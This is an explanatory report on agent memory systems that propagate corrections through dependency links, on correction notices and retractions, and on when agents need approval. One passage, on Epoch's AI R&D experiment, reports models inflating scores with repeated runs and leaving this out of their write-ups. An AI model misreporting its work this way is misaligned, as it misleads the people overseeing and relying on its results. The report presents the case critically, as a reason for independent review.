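A model can propose the missing connections, but it also has to judge them. In *TRACE* (2026), a memory system for teams of agents, one step scans broadly for earlier statements that a new observation might undermine. A second step checks the original observations to judge whether each statement could still be current. A shared topic isn't enough to make a statement outdated. For example, a conversation about train travel doesn't change an existing itinerary, but a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. Both steps rely on a model's judgement,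 so *TRACE* can't guarantee that it finds every dependency.

A model also has to judge whether the replacement is trustworthy. In *TRACE*, a newer item has to pass its own checks even after the old one is shown to be invalid.

### Tether: a failure upstream

Wang and colleagues built Tether, the memory system that stores the exact versions each verdict was based on, for agents that publish software and data. Such an agent verifies each object before publishing it and saves the verdict for later, because verification takes time or money. An object passes only if nothing is wrong with it and everything it depends on also passes.

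In one test history, a software library, grouse v2, uses a model, aspen v3, which depends through a chain of other components on a signing key, onyx v4. All three pass in the first session. In session 23 the user mentions in passing that someone has revoked the key. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds a note, accurate when written, that the library passed, and publishes the library.

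The announcement mentions the key, where the failure happened, but the damage appears in the library, so a search for "grouse v2" may return nothing about the key. If the search returns the same notes whether or not the key has failed, no model can tell from those notes which is the case. The model's only safe option is to verify the library again, which is the work the memory was supposed to save.

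Tether relies on an asymmetry of timing. When an agent reaches a verdict, the things it rests on are in view. When a failure arrives weeks later, they usually aren't. So Tether does its work at two different times:

1. When the agent saves a verdict, a model adds the exact versions on which the verdict rests.
2. When the agent later asks for notes, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If it finds a failure anywhere upstream, it shows the agent "not established" in place of "passed".

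The second step takes about 0.07 milliseconds and needs no model call. The agent doesn't see the links, only that the verdict no longer counts, so it verifies the object again.

### What the links prevented, and what they missed

The main test had 60 simulated histories and 720 requests. All the memories worked from the same conversations, and GPT-6 Luna both wrote the notes and acted as the agent. With plain factual notes, the agent published 62% of the objects that depended on something that had failed. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them (4 of 1,364) and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

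With plain notes, the agent did worse the further an object was from the failure. It published 55% of failing objects one link away and 71% of those three or more links away. When its notes contained nothing about the failed item and it decided without a check, it published 645 of 657. When its notes did mention the failed item, it still published 199 of 318, so showing a model the evidence only partly solves the problem. Even when both the writer and the agent saw the whole store, the agent published 25% of the upstream failures.

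Graphiti closes a fact's period of validity when a newer fact contradicts it, but it has no mechanism for a newer fact that undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a revoked key does not contradict "the library passed". The agent published only 8.7% of the upstream failures with Graphiti, but this was mainly because it distrusted the notes and rechecked most objects anyway.

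Tether's results depend on having the links. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the verdict, and the writer recorded 2,574 of 2,578 links. Wang and colleagues then separated the two:

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Upstream failures published with Tether | Upstream failures published with plain notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
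| One session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| Two sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

The agent published 1 failing object in 370 where the chain of links was complete, and 40 in 81 where a link was missing. The 22.1% in the last row is uncertain because it comes from few histories, but it is clear enough that the figure rises because a dependency that arrives late has to go into a record the writer may not have in view.

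Using a weaker writer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had a similar effect. Tether's rate was 30%, compared with 78% for plain notes. In about half of the errors the writer had missed a link, and in the rest it had never recorded the failure. It missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Luna.

A research agent has one advantage over Tether's agents because it usually draws its conclusions itself and knows what it used. When the steel agent subtracts 5 micrometres from each reading, note A is in its context window. But if it learns two sessions later that the coated samples came from a different batch, it has to open C1 and add that link deliberately.

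### Where to keep the warning

Wang and colleagues also tried storing "not established" permanently in the affected verdicts instead of working it out each time a verdict was read. The share of upstream failures published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. Later writers read values that no session had stated, and they left more of the failed items marked as passing. Giving the agent the upstream records instead of the withdrawn verdict avoided some checks but raised the share to 2.6% and used 55% more tokens.

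This is compatible with recording every change of status as a dated event if the agent distinguishes decisions from warnings. Its retraction of C1 on 9 June is a decision and belongs in the store. The warning that C3 depends on something now in doubt follows from the links, so code can work it out whenever someone opens C3. Once the agent has reviewed C3, the outcome is also a decision and belongs in the store.

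### How much of the lineage needs repair

An agent that has found everything downstream of an error may not have to change all of it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, separate three groups of conclusions:

- Descendants drew on the faulty fact, directly or through other conclusions.
- Update-sensitive descendants are those whose correct answer changes when someone corrects the fact.
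- Stale descendants are those whose saved answer is now wrong.

Suppose an agent believes that ports A and B are both open and concludes that a shipment can go ahead, which requires only one of them. If it later learns that port A was closed, the conclusion is a descendant of the error but is still correct. The conclusions whose right answer changes may also not be the ones whose saved answer is wrong, because an agent may have made a mistake when it first drew a conclusion. Its saved answer may then be wrong even though the correction didn't change the right answer, or may happen to match the new right answer.

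In their test, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, 6 of them wrong, and saved yes/no conclusions based on them. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, an audit corrected it if it was wrong. DeepSeek, one of the two models, made no mistakes in drawing its conclusions. Of its 2,630 pairs of a correction and a conclusion that depended on the corrected fact, 682 (about a quarter) involved a stale answer.

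On 462 questions asked after a correction, accuracy was 0.907 when the stale conclusion stayed in memory next to the corrected fact, and 0.996 when the researchers removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form gave 0.991, so the conclusion's content lowered accuracy, not the extra text.

### A sufficient subset of the support

In Chae and colleagues' terms, a certificate is a subset of the support that is enough to force the conclusion, whatever the rest turns out to be. If the rule is "yes if at least two of four suppliers are on time", and suppliers A and B are on time while C and D are late, then A and B form a certificate. A correction to C can't change the answer, so the agent doesn't need to follow a link from C.

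The researchers asked a model to name the memories that materially supported each conclusion, and used only those links to find what needed repair. With conclusions stacked five levels deep, the links led to about half of all the descendants. Across all depths, they still led to 95–100% of the stale ones. Which links the model kept was decisive:

| Links used for the repair | Stale conclusions reached |
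|---|---|
| Those the model named as support | 98% / 100% |
| The same number, chosen at random with the same accuracy | 66% / 68% |
| Only facts that would flip the answer by themselves | 83% / 85% |

The first figure in each pair is for conclusions drawn by GPT-5.6 Luna and the second is for those drawn by DeepSeek. The last row shows the risk of linking an answer to a fact only if the answer would change without it. If three of four suppliers are on time, no single supplier is decisive, so the assistant would record no links. Two later corrections could then make the answer wrong without triggering a repair.

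Chae and colleagues prove that the saved conclusions stay consistent with the current facts after any series of corrections, including simultaneous ones, under these conditions:

1. The dependencies don't change over time, and each conclusion follows from its support by a fixed rule.
2. The agent applies that rule correctly whenever it saves a conclusion.
3. The recorded links for each conclusion include a certificate.
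4. After a correction, the agent withdraws everything that the links reach. It then re-derives those conclusions in order, starting with the ones nearest the correction, and records new links.
5. When it re-derives a conclusion, it uses all the current support, including items that it left out of the certificate.

The proof relies on the fact that a certificate guarantees the same answer as long as nothing in it changes. If something in it changes, the agent can follow the links to it.

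The fifth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an audit finds that supplier C was on time after all, and the agent rightly ignores this. Later it learns that A was late. With only A and B on record, it would answer no, but the right answer is still yes because B and C were on time. An agent can therefore leave some links out when it searches for affected conclusions, but it must keep the full list of support to re-derive them. When the researchers withheld a quarter of the required support during re-derivation, the model's links reached only 80% of the stale conclusions.

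Real models sometimes fail to meet the second condition. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 errors in applying the rules, and these accounted for all 16 stale conclusions that its repairs missed.

In live runs, following certificates or the model's links cut the number of re-derivations by 44–57%. But asking a model to name the supporting memories used about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only about 2,500. The method makes sense when re-deriving a conclusion takes hours of computation, and it also needs redundancy. On a public benchmark where each answer depends on a chain of lookups, 94–100% of the affected intermediate answers changed after a correction, so the agent could skip little of the re-derivation.

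Most numerical conclusions are like those chains. C1's figure of 25% follows only from all of its support taken together. But the two readings are enough on their own to establish C2, as long as the gauge error was the same for both.

### Three other repair systems

Yiqi Wang is first author on the Tether paper and on two papers about repairing a wider range of notes, so those two are not independent of Tether. They differ mainly in whether the system receives its links or has to find them.

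Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supply the links by hand. When new evidence arrives, a model decides which notes it directly replaces, and code then updates the notes and decisions that depend on them. A replaced note becomes "superseded", a note it supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the supported note becomes "historical only". In the steel study, A would be superseded, C1 would need verification, and a decision that relied on C1 would become historical only.

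PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Without the step that passes a change along the links, the number of wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.0574). Each test case had only six old notes, and the answering model could be given up to five entries at once, so it nearly always had the new evidence and could work out the consequences without this step. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 83%.

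The test also can't show whether PACMI downgrades notes it should keep. Every case had the same chain of three notes, and the second and third always should have been downgraded. No case included a descendant that should survive, like C2.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a system that finds the links between claims itself. It identifies possible links from clues such as a shared task, an earlier derivation or words like "because". For each one, a model then checks whether the later claim would still hold if the earlier one failed and all the other evidence stayed the same. If the later claim would fail, the link is strict. If the earlier claim only contributes, the link is weak, and if it makes no difference, StateGraph drops the link. When an earlier claim fails, StateGraph marks a strictly dependent claim as stale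 only if that claim has no other support. A weakly dependent claim without other support becomes "uncertain".

This resembles the single-fact test that missed 15–17% of stale conclusions in Chae and colleagues' study. Keeping weak links reduces the problem because StateGraph still reviews the claim. But it does not follow weak links any further, so a conclusion built on an uncertain claim may go unreviewed.

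On 50 cases written by the researchers, StateGraph had an F1 score of 61.7% for finding links. F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of found links that are true. StateGraph scored 79.5% for identifying which later claims had lost their support, partly because this measure doesn't count links to claims that survive. CUPMem, which reviews related entries whenever new information arrives, scored 64.3% on this second task. The gap was widest for claims three or more steps from the change (75.1% to 49.1%), though only ten cases were that deep.

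In StateGraph, testing each link and searching for other support both reduced over-retraction. The full system wrongly invalidated 5.2% of the claims that should have survived. This rose to 19.0% when the researchers removed the test of each link, to 21.0% when they removed the search for other support, and to 25.0% when they marked everything within reach as stale. They ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs they pooled. The same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can pass through all three stages.

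Like PACMI, *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is given its links, but it also rebuilds what it withdraws. It covers summaries, saved results and reusable skills as well as single claims. The system first takes everything downstream of the failure out of service. It then selects what is worth rebuilding, rebuilds it in order, and puts an item back into service only if the new version passes its tests and everything the item depends on has been repaired too.

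To choose, it gives each item *i* a value *w*ᵢ and a repair cost *c*ᵢ, and looks for the set with the highest total of

*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ,

where λ sets how much cost matters. No item may be in the set without the repaired items it needs. Suppose C1 would score −1 by itself because the calculation is expensive, and C3 would score +3 but needs C1. Repairing both gives +2, so the system repairs both. A standard algorithm finds the best set exactly.

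In tests on records of agents using online tools, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the candidates for repair after a correction. Repairing everything possible would have restored 48.8%, but used almost twice the resources. Withdrawing items is therefore easier than repairing them, since more than half of the candidates were never restored. Replacements also needed thorough checks, because checking format alone would have let through 88.6% of the faulty ones, and checking task performance alone would have let through 29.8%.

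Six existing memory programs, including Mem0 and Graphiti, left 70–94% of the affected items in service. MemoRepair left none, but its design guarantees this when the links are complete. Chae and colleagues object to the measure because it counts every derived item left in service as a failure, even if the item is still correct.

| System | Source of the links | Treatment of affected items |
|---|---|---|
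| Tether | A model writes them with each verdict | Code hides the verdict at reading time, and the agent checks again |
| Chae and colleagues' method | A model names the support for each conclusion | The agent re-derives everything the links reach |
| PACMI | Given | Code assigns one of four statuses |
| StateGraph | A model finds and tests them | Claims become stale or uncertain unless other support remains |
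| MemoRepair | Given | The system withdraws everything, then rebuilds and tests what is worth repairing |

DeepRewind's rollback also follows links, but from commitments that an agent made during a single investigation.

### The repair procedure

These systems agree on most of what an agent should do when part of its support fails:

1. Mark the failure on the exact record at fault, with the date and the reason.
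2. Follow the dependency links forward from that record to every conclusion, summary, plan and report that used it. Then search the store for related terms, because some links will be missing.
3. Put everything on the list under review before repairing any of it, so that no other session uses it in the meantime.
4. Sort the list so that each item comes after everything on which it depends.
5. Re-derive each conclusion from its full current support, and keep it, supersede it or retract it.
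6. Save new links for every conclusion reviewed. If a conclusion has not changed, release it, along with any items that were on the list only because of it.
7. Flag anything that the agent can't correct inside the store, such as a report that it has already sent.

MemoRepair took about half as long without the third step, but all the affected items stayed in use during the repair. If another agent urgently needs an affected item, it can re-derive that item first.

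In the steel study, the agent goes through the procedure twice, once when note A fails and again when the recalibration arrives:

| Item | Depends on | 9 June: note A is unreliable | 12 June: gauge reads 5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | None | Withdrawn | Replaced by the recalibration |
| C1 | M1, M2, note A | Retracted; the cut is an open question | Re-derived: (50 − 40)/50 = 20% |
| C2 | M1, M2, note A | Checked and kept, now supported by M1, M2 and the assumption of an equal error | Checked and kept: 50 is more than 40 |
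| C3 | C1, the 22% threshold | Retracted; open question | Reversed: 20% is below 22%, so the coating fails |
| R | C1, C3 | Flagged: its recommendation has lost its support | Flagged: it gives the wrong figure and the wrong recommendation |

On 12 June the agent has to review C1 before C3. If it started with C3, it would find either no figure or, if the store still showed the old one, 25%, in which case it would confirm that the coating passes. A retracted conclusion also has to keep its links. C3 was already withdrawn by 12 June, and without its link to C1 the agent would have no way to know that the new 20% figure settles C3 as well.

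The search in step 2 should include "gauge", "calibration", "25%" and the names of the samples. It would find documents such as a project summary that repeats the 25%, or a client cost estimate that used it. Some results will have nothing to do with note A, and the agent can dismiss those after reading them. A narrower search might miss something the agent needs to review.

### Missing links

If one link in a chain is missing, a correction doesn't reach anything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of MemoRepair's links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These are roughly the rates to expect if every item were connected to the failure by a chain of 19 links and losing any one link broke the chain (1 − 0.99^19 is 17%, and 1 − 0.95^19 is 62%). In Tether's tests, where the chains were much shorter, removing 5% of the links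 led the agent to publish only 5.8% of the upstream failures.

So the longer a project builds on its own conclusions, the more complete its links have to be. An agent can shorten the chains by linking an important conclusion directly to the source records and assumptions behind it, as the ATMS does with its labels. C3 would then link to note A as well as to C1, so it would still turn up in the search if the link between C1 and note A were missing.

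Real announcements can be vague too. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 security advisories for the programming language Go. When the user forwarded the advisory and asked for a recheck, Tether stopped every failure downstream. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, with a range of version numbers, the writer left most of the affected versions marked as passing. Only a separate rule, which treats any verdict as unreliable if its support has a newer version, kept Tether safe downstream. Without that rule, the agent would have published 54% of the failing objects in the passing-mention case.

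### Needless rechecks

That rule also causes needless work. In the main test, it withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. Even after a recheck confirms a verdict, the rule withdraws it again the next time the agent reads it, because the newer version is still on record. A research agent can avoid this by saving the outcome of each review with the versions it covered, and reopening the question only when a newer version arrives.

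Extra links do less harm than missing ones. Adding 20% spurious links doubled the checks per unaffected object, from 0.15 to 0.30, but did not make the agent publish more failures. An agent that is unsure whether a conclusion used a certain record should therefore save the link and mark it as doubtful. This holds only if a link triggers a review. If the system instead withdraws everything it can reach through the links without rechecking it, spurious links cause sound conclusions to be withdrawn.

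### When to recheck everything

Instead of following links, an agent can stop trusting all its saved conclusions after any failure and re-derive each one before using it again, which Wang and colleagues call a global flush. In the main test, the flush was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. When the user stated the dependencies in separate sessions, the flush let through none of 451 upstream failures, while Tether missed about one in eleven. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should verify everything if its links are incomplete and it can't tolerate a single failure.

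A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Let *q* be the share of saved conclusions that the failure really affects, *m* the share of those that the links miss, *c* the cost of rechecking one conclusion, and *H* the cost of leaving an affected one in use. Following links costs *q*(1 − *m*)*c* + *qmH* per conclusion, and rechecking everything costs *c*. Rechecking everything is cheaper when

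*H*/*c* > (1 − *q*(1 − *m*))/(*qm*).

Suppose the failure affects a quarter of the conclusions and the links miss 10% of those. The agent should then recheck everything if overlooking one error would be worse than doing 31 rechecks. If the links miss only 1%, the threshold rises to about 300 rechecks.

The flush is less suitable when failures are frequent, because each one makes the agent start over. It can also discard finished work. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a joint release depends on a completed implementation and an audit whose receipt turns out to be invalid. Resetting both projects leads to the right decision about the release, but the agent may then redo the implementation even though nothing was wrong with it.

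The steel agent should recheck everything, because it has only three conclusions and each takes one line of arithmetic. In the Amazon campaign, a single iteration could take 19 hours, so a flush would not have been feasible for most results. An agent in that position can follow its links day to day and recheck the full chain, back to the source records, only for the few conclusions about to go into a report. Neither agent should ever flush the source records.

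## Telling the people who relied on the conclusion

By the end of 12 June, the steel agent's store has the right answer, but the client still has report R, which gives 25% and recommends the coating. The agent can't change that copy by editing its own files. The client may also have quoted the 25% in a budget or passed R to another agent that saved the figure in its own store. These copies have no dependency link to note A, so the agent can correct them only by telling somebody.

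### The notice for report R

A correction notice should say what the agent claimed, what it now believes, why it changed its mind, what else is affected, what still stands and what the reader should do. The notice for R could have the subject line "Correction to report R: the coating does not meet your 22% threshold" and the following text:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What report R claimed | The coating cuts metal loss by 25% and meets your threshold. The report recommended it. |
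| What the evidence now shows | The coating cuts metal loss by 20%, from 50 to 40 micrometres. It does not meet your threshold, and the recommendation no longer stands. |
| Why this changed | Report R subtracted 5 micrometres from each gauge reading because of a calibration note that nobody had checked. A recalibration on 12 June showed that the gauge reads 5 micrometres too low. |
| What else is affected | Anything that uses the 25%, or the metal losses of 40 micrometres (bare) and 30 (coated), such as a cost estimate. Other measurements corrected with the same note are also wrong. |
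| What still stands | Coated samples lost 10 micrometres less metal than bare ones. |
| What to do | Do not approve the coating on the basis of report R. If you have already ordered it, check whether you can pause the order. Please forward this notice to anyone who has the report. |

The subject line gives the outcome because some people will read nothing else. "Updated figures for report R" would be accurate, but a busy client might leave it for later.

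If the reader is another agent, the notice should also give the exact versions (C1 version 1, superseded by version 2) and attach M1, M2 and the recalibration, so that the agent can re-derive the 20% itself. The agent particularly needs the line about what still stands, because in tests by Park, Lim and Choi, models that learned only that a reason had been withdrawn often gave up answers that the remaining evidence supported.

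### What journals do

Scientific journals have long issued such notices, and many take guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). In August 2025, COPE updated its retraction guidelines and added separate guidance on expressions of concern, which warn readers about a paper before the editor knows whether it needs a correction or a retraction.

According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an editor should publish an expression of concern when doubts are credible enough to justify alerting readers but there is too little information to decide. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a correction is for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions, and a retraction is for misconduct or clear evidence that the findings are unreliable.

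The steel study would need two of the three:

| Situation | Journal equivalent |
|---|---|
| 9 June: note A is unreliable and the gauge error is unknown | Expression of concern |
| 12 June: the cut is 20% and the recommendation reverses | Retraction, followed by a new report |
| The same recalibration, if the client's threshold had been 18% | Correction, because the recommendation would survive |

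The size of the numerical error is the same in the last two rows. What differs is whether it changes the advice.

On 9 June the agent doesn't have enough information for the full notice, but it can send a short one:

> Please don't act on the recommendation in report R yet. It relies on a gauge calibration that has turned out to be unreliable, so we don't know how much the coating cuts metal loss. Coated steel did lose less metal than bare steel. We'll send a corrected figure once the gauge has been recalibrated.

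COPE asks editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as possible once they are convinced it is warranted. It says they shouldn't wait for uncooperative authors or for the outcome of an institution's investigation. It sets no deadline, because cases vary. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this guidance is too vague and that a notice should follow within a few weeks of the decision. An agent can write a notice within minutes, so it has little excuse for waiting.

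The guidelines also ask that notices be free to read and give specific information. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained that some notices contain only the fact that the paper has been retracted, so readers cannot tell what the problem is.

They also allow retraction of a systematic review if its conclusions rely on content that has since been corrected or retracted. This is the journal version of following a dependency link, and it only works if somebody checks the work that cites the faulty paper. flyingpenguin's blog post *Integrity Breach* describes a paper on ChatGPT in education that was published in May 2025 and retracted in April 2026, by which time it had 504 citations. The blogger found no sign that anyone had flagged the citing papers for re-examination.

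### How long retracted papers stay in use

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Later works cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after their retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 total.

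Citing a paper after its retraction is harmless if the citation mentions the retraction, but few do. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites Hsiao and Schneider's 2021 study of biomedical articles, which found that only 5.4% of passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction.

OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so an author who checked there would nearly always have seen the warning. But a mark in a database helps only the people who check it, so the agent should send the notice to everyone who received R, as well as marking R in its own store.

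Uses made before the retraction count too. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) treats a citation as a problem if an editor added it before the retraction and nobody flagged it afterwards. A client's cost estimate from May would have the same problem, because the client reasonably used the 25% figure at the time and has no reason to look it up again.

AI tools have not solved this problem for their users. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools about 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why.

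| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for research, did worst. The right-hand column may make some tools look better than they are, because a tool that failed to find a retracted paper couldn't recommend it. These were free versions from mid-2025, and today's agents are much more capable. But an agent still has to look up a paper's current status, since its training data may contain only the original. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that one large collection of papers used for training contains roughly a third of the retracted papers searched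 for (about 12,200 of 38,422).

A research agent should check the status of every paper that supports a conclusion when it saves the conclusion and again before it sends a report.

### Corrections to AI results in mathematics

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On the site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but it had not produced new proofs.

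The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the original posts were deleted. Deletion stops a post from spreading, but anyone who follows a link to it finds neither the claim nor the correction. The case is also weak evidence of what models can do now. In May 2026, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

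OpenAI handled its next correction better. On 14 February 2026, it published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for testing whether AI can write correct proofs. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Six days after the attempts were published, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that OpenAI had initially thought its solution to problem 2 was likely correct but now believed it was wrong. It credited the official First Proof commentary and community analysis.

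That statement covers most of what a notice needs. It gives the old belief, the new one and the source of the correction, and it lists five other attempts that OpenAI still considered likely to be correct. It leaves out what was wrong with the proof, so a reader who had used a step from it would have to look elsewhere to find out whether that step was sound.

In the third case, the correction itself was wrong. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results, including one about games in which two players who share quantum states play many rounds at once. An early audit reported that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain why they have withdrawn that objection in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*.

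The proof picks out a set of rounds *D* and looks at the average chance of *losing* one of the other rounds, given that the players win all those in *D*. The condition is that this average exceeds a number δ:

average of P(not *W*ᵢ | *W*_D) > δ,

where *W*ᵢ means winning round *i* and *W*_D means winning every round in *D*. The manuscript writes "not" as a bar over *W*ᵢ. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The objection made sense for the altered formula, but OpenAI's proof didn't contain that formula.

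Inspecting the typeset manuscript revealed the missing bar, though Sienicki and Sienicki don't say who spotted it. In their revised audit of 25 August, they withdrew the objection and recorded no confirmed error in that proof. They argue that a withdrawn objection should stay on record with the reason, so readers can see why the assessment changed.

A mistaken objection can spread as far as a mistaken result. By 12 August another preprint, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), had used the disputed step, without proving it again, to prove a stronger theorem. Anyone who believed the objection would have had to doubt that theorem too. An agent that has sent a mistaken correction should therefore send the same recipients a second notice withdrawing it. Before sending any correction, it should check the alleged error against the original document. In the steel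 study, that means opening note A rather than relying on a message about it.

### Write-ups that overstate the results

Outsiders found the first two of these errors, so it helps to give readers enough evidence to check a claim. Checking is harder when the write-up leaves out the inconvenient parts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows how this can happen.

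Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It then compared their techniques with a human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance.

Both models reported inflated scores because they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five equally good runs will on average be about 1.2 points above their true level. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in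 passing and only for some metrics. Sol left them out of its write-up.

The write-ups also described the techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had little effect or drew on existing methods. Owen and Bye say that the texts "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence would not have been enough to reveal the problems. Epoch's researchers found them by reviewing the submissions and comparing them with what the models had done.

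This is a reason not to leave a correction notice entirely to the agent that made the mistake. The agent could write that "recalibration has slightly revised the measured benefit", which is true of a change from 25% to 20% but leaves out the failed threshold. A separate instance should compare the notice with the logs and look for omissions that would matter to a reader. If the agent measured the reference sample five times, the notice or its attachments should give all five readings.

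### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The version published on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) discusses cases where the assistant understands a task but makes mistakes carrying it out. It suggests limiting the harm by trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) adds that the Spec sets default behaviours for honesty and factuality, and presents tests that measure how well models follow the Spec.

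This framework applies less clearly to an agent's saved notes. *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), a March episode of the OpenAI Podcast, explained that the Spec doesn't describe all of ChatGPT and named memory among the product features that also shape what users see. Still, rules about accuracy and uncertainty apply to whatever the agent tells a user, including anything from an old note. If the agent repeats "25%" to the client on 9 June without mentioning the doubt about note A, it is overstating its confidence, even if it copies its notes exactly.

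### When to interrupt someone

People would soon ignore an agent that reported every change in its notes. Some of the changes would be false alarms, as when Tether withdrew sound verdicts. The agent has to weigh the disruption of interrupting people against the harm of waiting until its next routine report.

Let *r* be the chance that the problem really changes the advice, *p* the chance that the reader acts on the old advice before the next report, *L* the loss if that happens, and *I* the cost of interrupting. The agent should interrupt when

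*rpL* > *I*.

Suppose that on 9 June there is a 50% chance that the coating fails the threshold, a 10% chance that the client orders it within the week, and a loss of $40,000 if the client orders the wrong coating. Waiting has an expected cost of $2,000, far more than the value of a few minutes of the client's time. These inputs are guesses, but telling the client now would still be worthwhile if the expected cost of waiting were only $200.

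By contrast, the change to C2 on 9 June affected only its support, so *r* is zero for anyone who relied only on C2. The agent can log that change without contacting anybody. Some changes fall between these extremes, such as a corrected figure in an appendix. Readers would want to know about them but don't need to today, so the agent should list them together in the next report.

The rule's one weakness is that an agent often can't know who is relying on a conclusion. If it has sent a report outside the project and the main recommendation has lost its support, it should assume that somebody is relying on that recommendation.

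### Which corrections need a person's approval

Requiring approval for every correction would leave people using a wrong answer while the request waits in a queue. Requiring none would let an agent publish a false alarm like the one about the missing bar. A reasonable division depends on who will read the correction and whether the agent can undo it:

| Action | Approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Change the status of C1 in the store | No, because the old version stays on file |
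| Warn the client on 9 June, or send the full notice on 12 June | No, if the agent may already send the client reports |
| Write to a supplier or regulator to whom the client forwarded R | Yes, from the client |
| Say publicly that another person's work contains an error | Yes, after someone has checked the original document |
| Cancel an order for the coating | Yes, from the client |
| Delete the gauge readings or note A | Yes, and usually the answer should be no |

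The second row matters most because an agent that could send R without approval but needed permission to correct it would spread errors faster than it could fix them. If a person had to approve R, the same person should normally approve the full notice. The agent can still ask in advance for permission to send a short warning in an emergency, with wording like that of 9 June.

Whoever approves a correction should decide whether and how to send it, but not what the evidence shows. If a manager asks the agent to hold back the notice until the client has signed the contract, the agent can pass on any reasons for the delay, but it should not keep describing the coating as suitable. The store should record the request, its date and the requester's name.

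After sending the notice, the agent should record who it was sent to and when, and ask the client to confirm that it arrived. If the client doesn't confirm, the agent should assume in a later session that the client is still relying on the 25% and try again, perhaps through another contact.

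## Testing whether an agent revises its conclusions well

After the recalibration, the steel agent's store records that the coating cuts metal loss by 20%. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with another study can't tell from that figure whether the agent derived it from the readings or copied it from a message. The agent could also have kept C2, the conclusion that coated steel loses less metal, because coatings usually work, without looking at any samples.

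### Editing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show why a single run can't test whether an agent revises its conclusions well. Two agents can take the same steps and give the same answer on the original data, yet respond differently once the data change, so a test has to change the data.

They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, which measures gene activity cell by cell, and four synthetic genetics problems. They made three edited versions of the data for each question:

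- A harmless change shuffles the cells and genes and renames samples, so the right answer stays the same.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question, so the data no longer support any answer.
- A reversal makes the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

A statistic chosen in advance confirmed what each version supported. Each run started fresh and had no web access. The table shows the results for the 18 biology questions. In the last column, an answer counts only if it was right at first, it changed or came with a warning after the withdrawal, and it followed the reversal.

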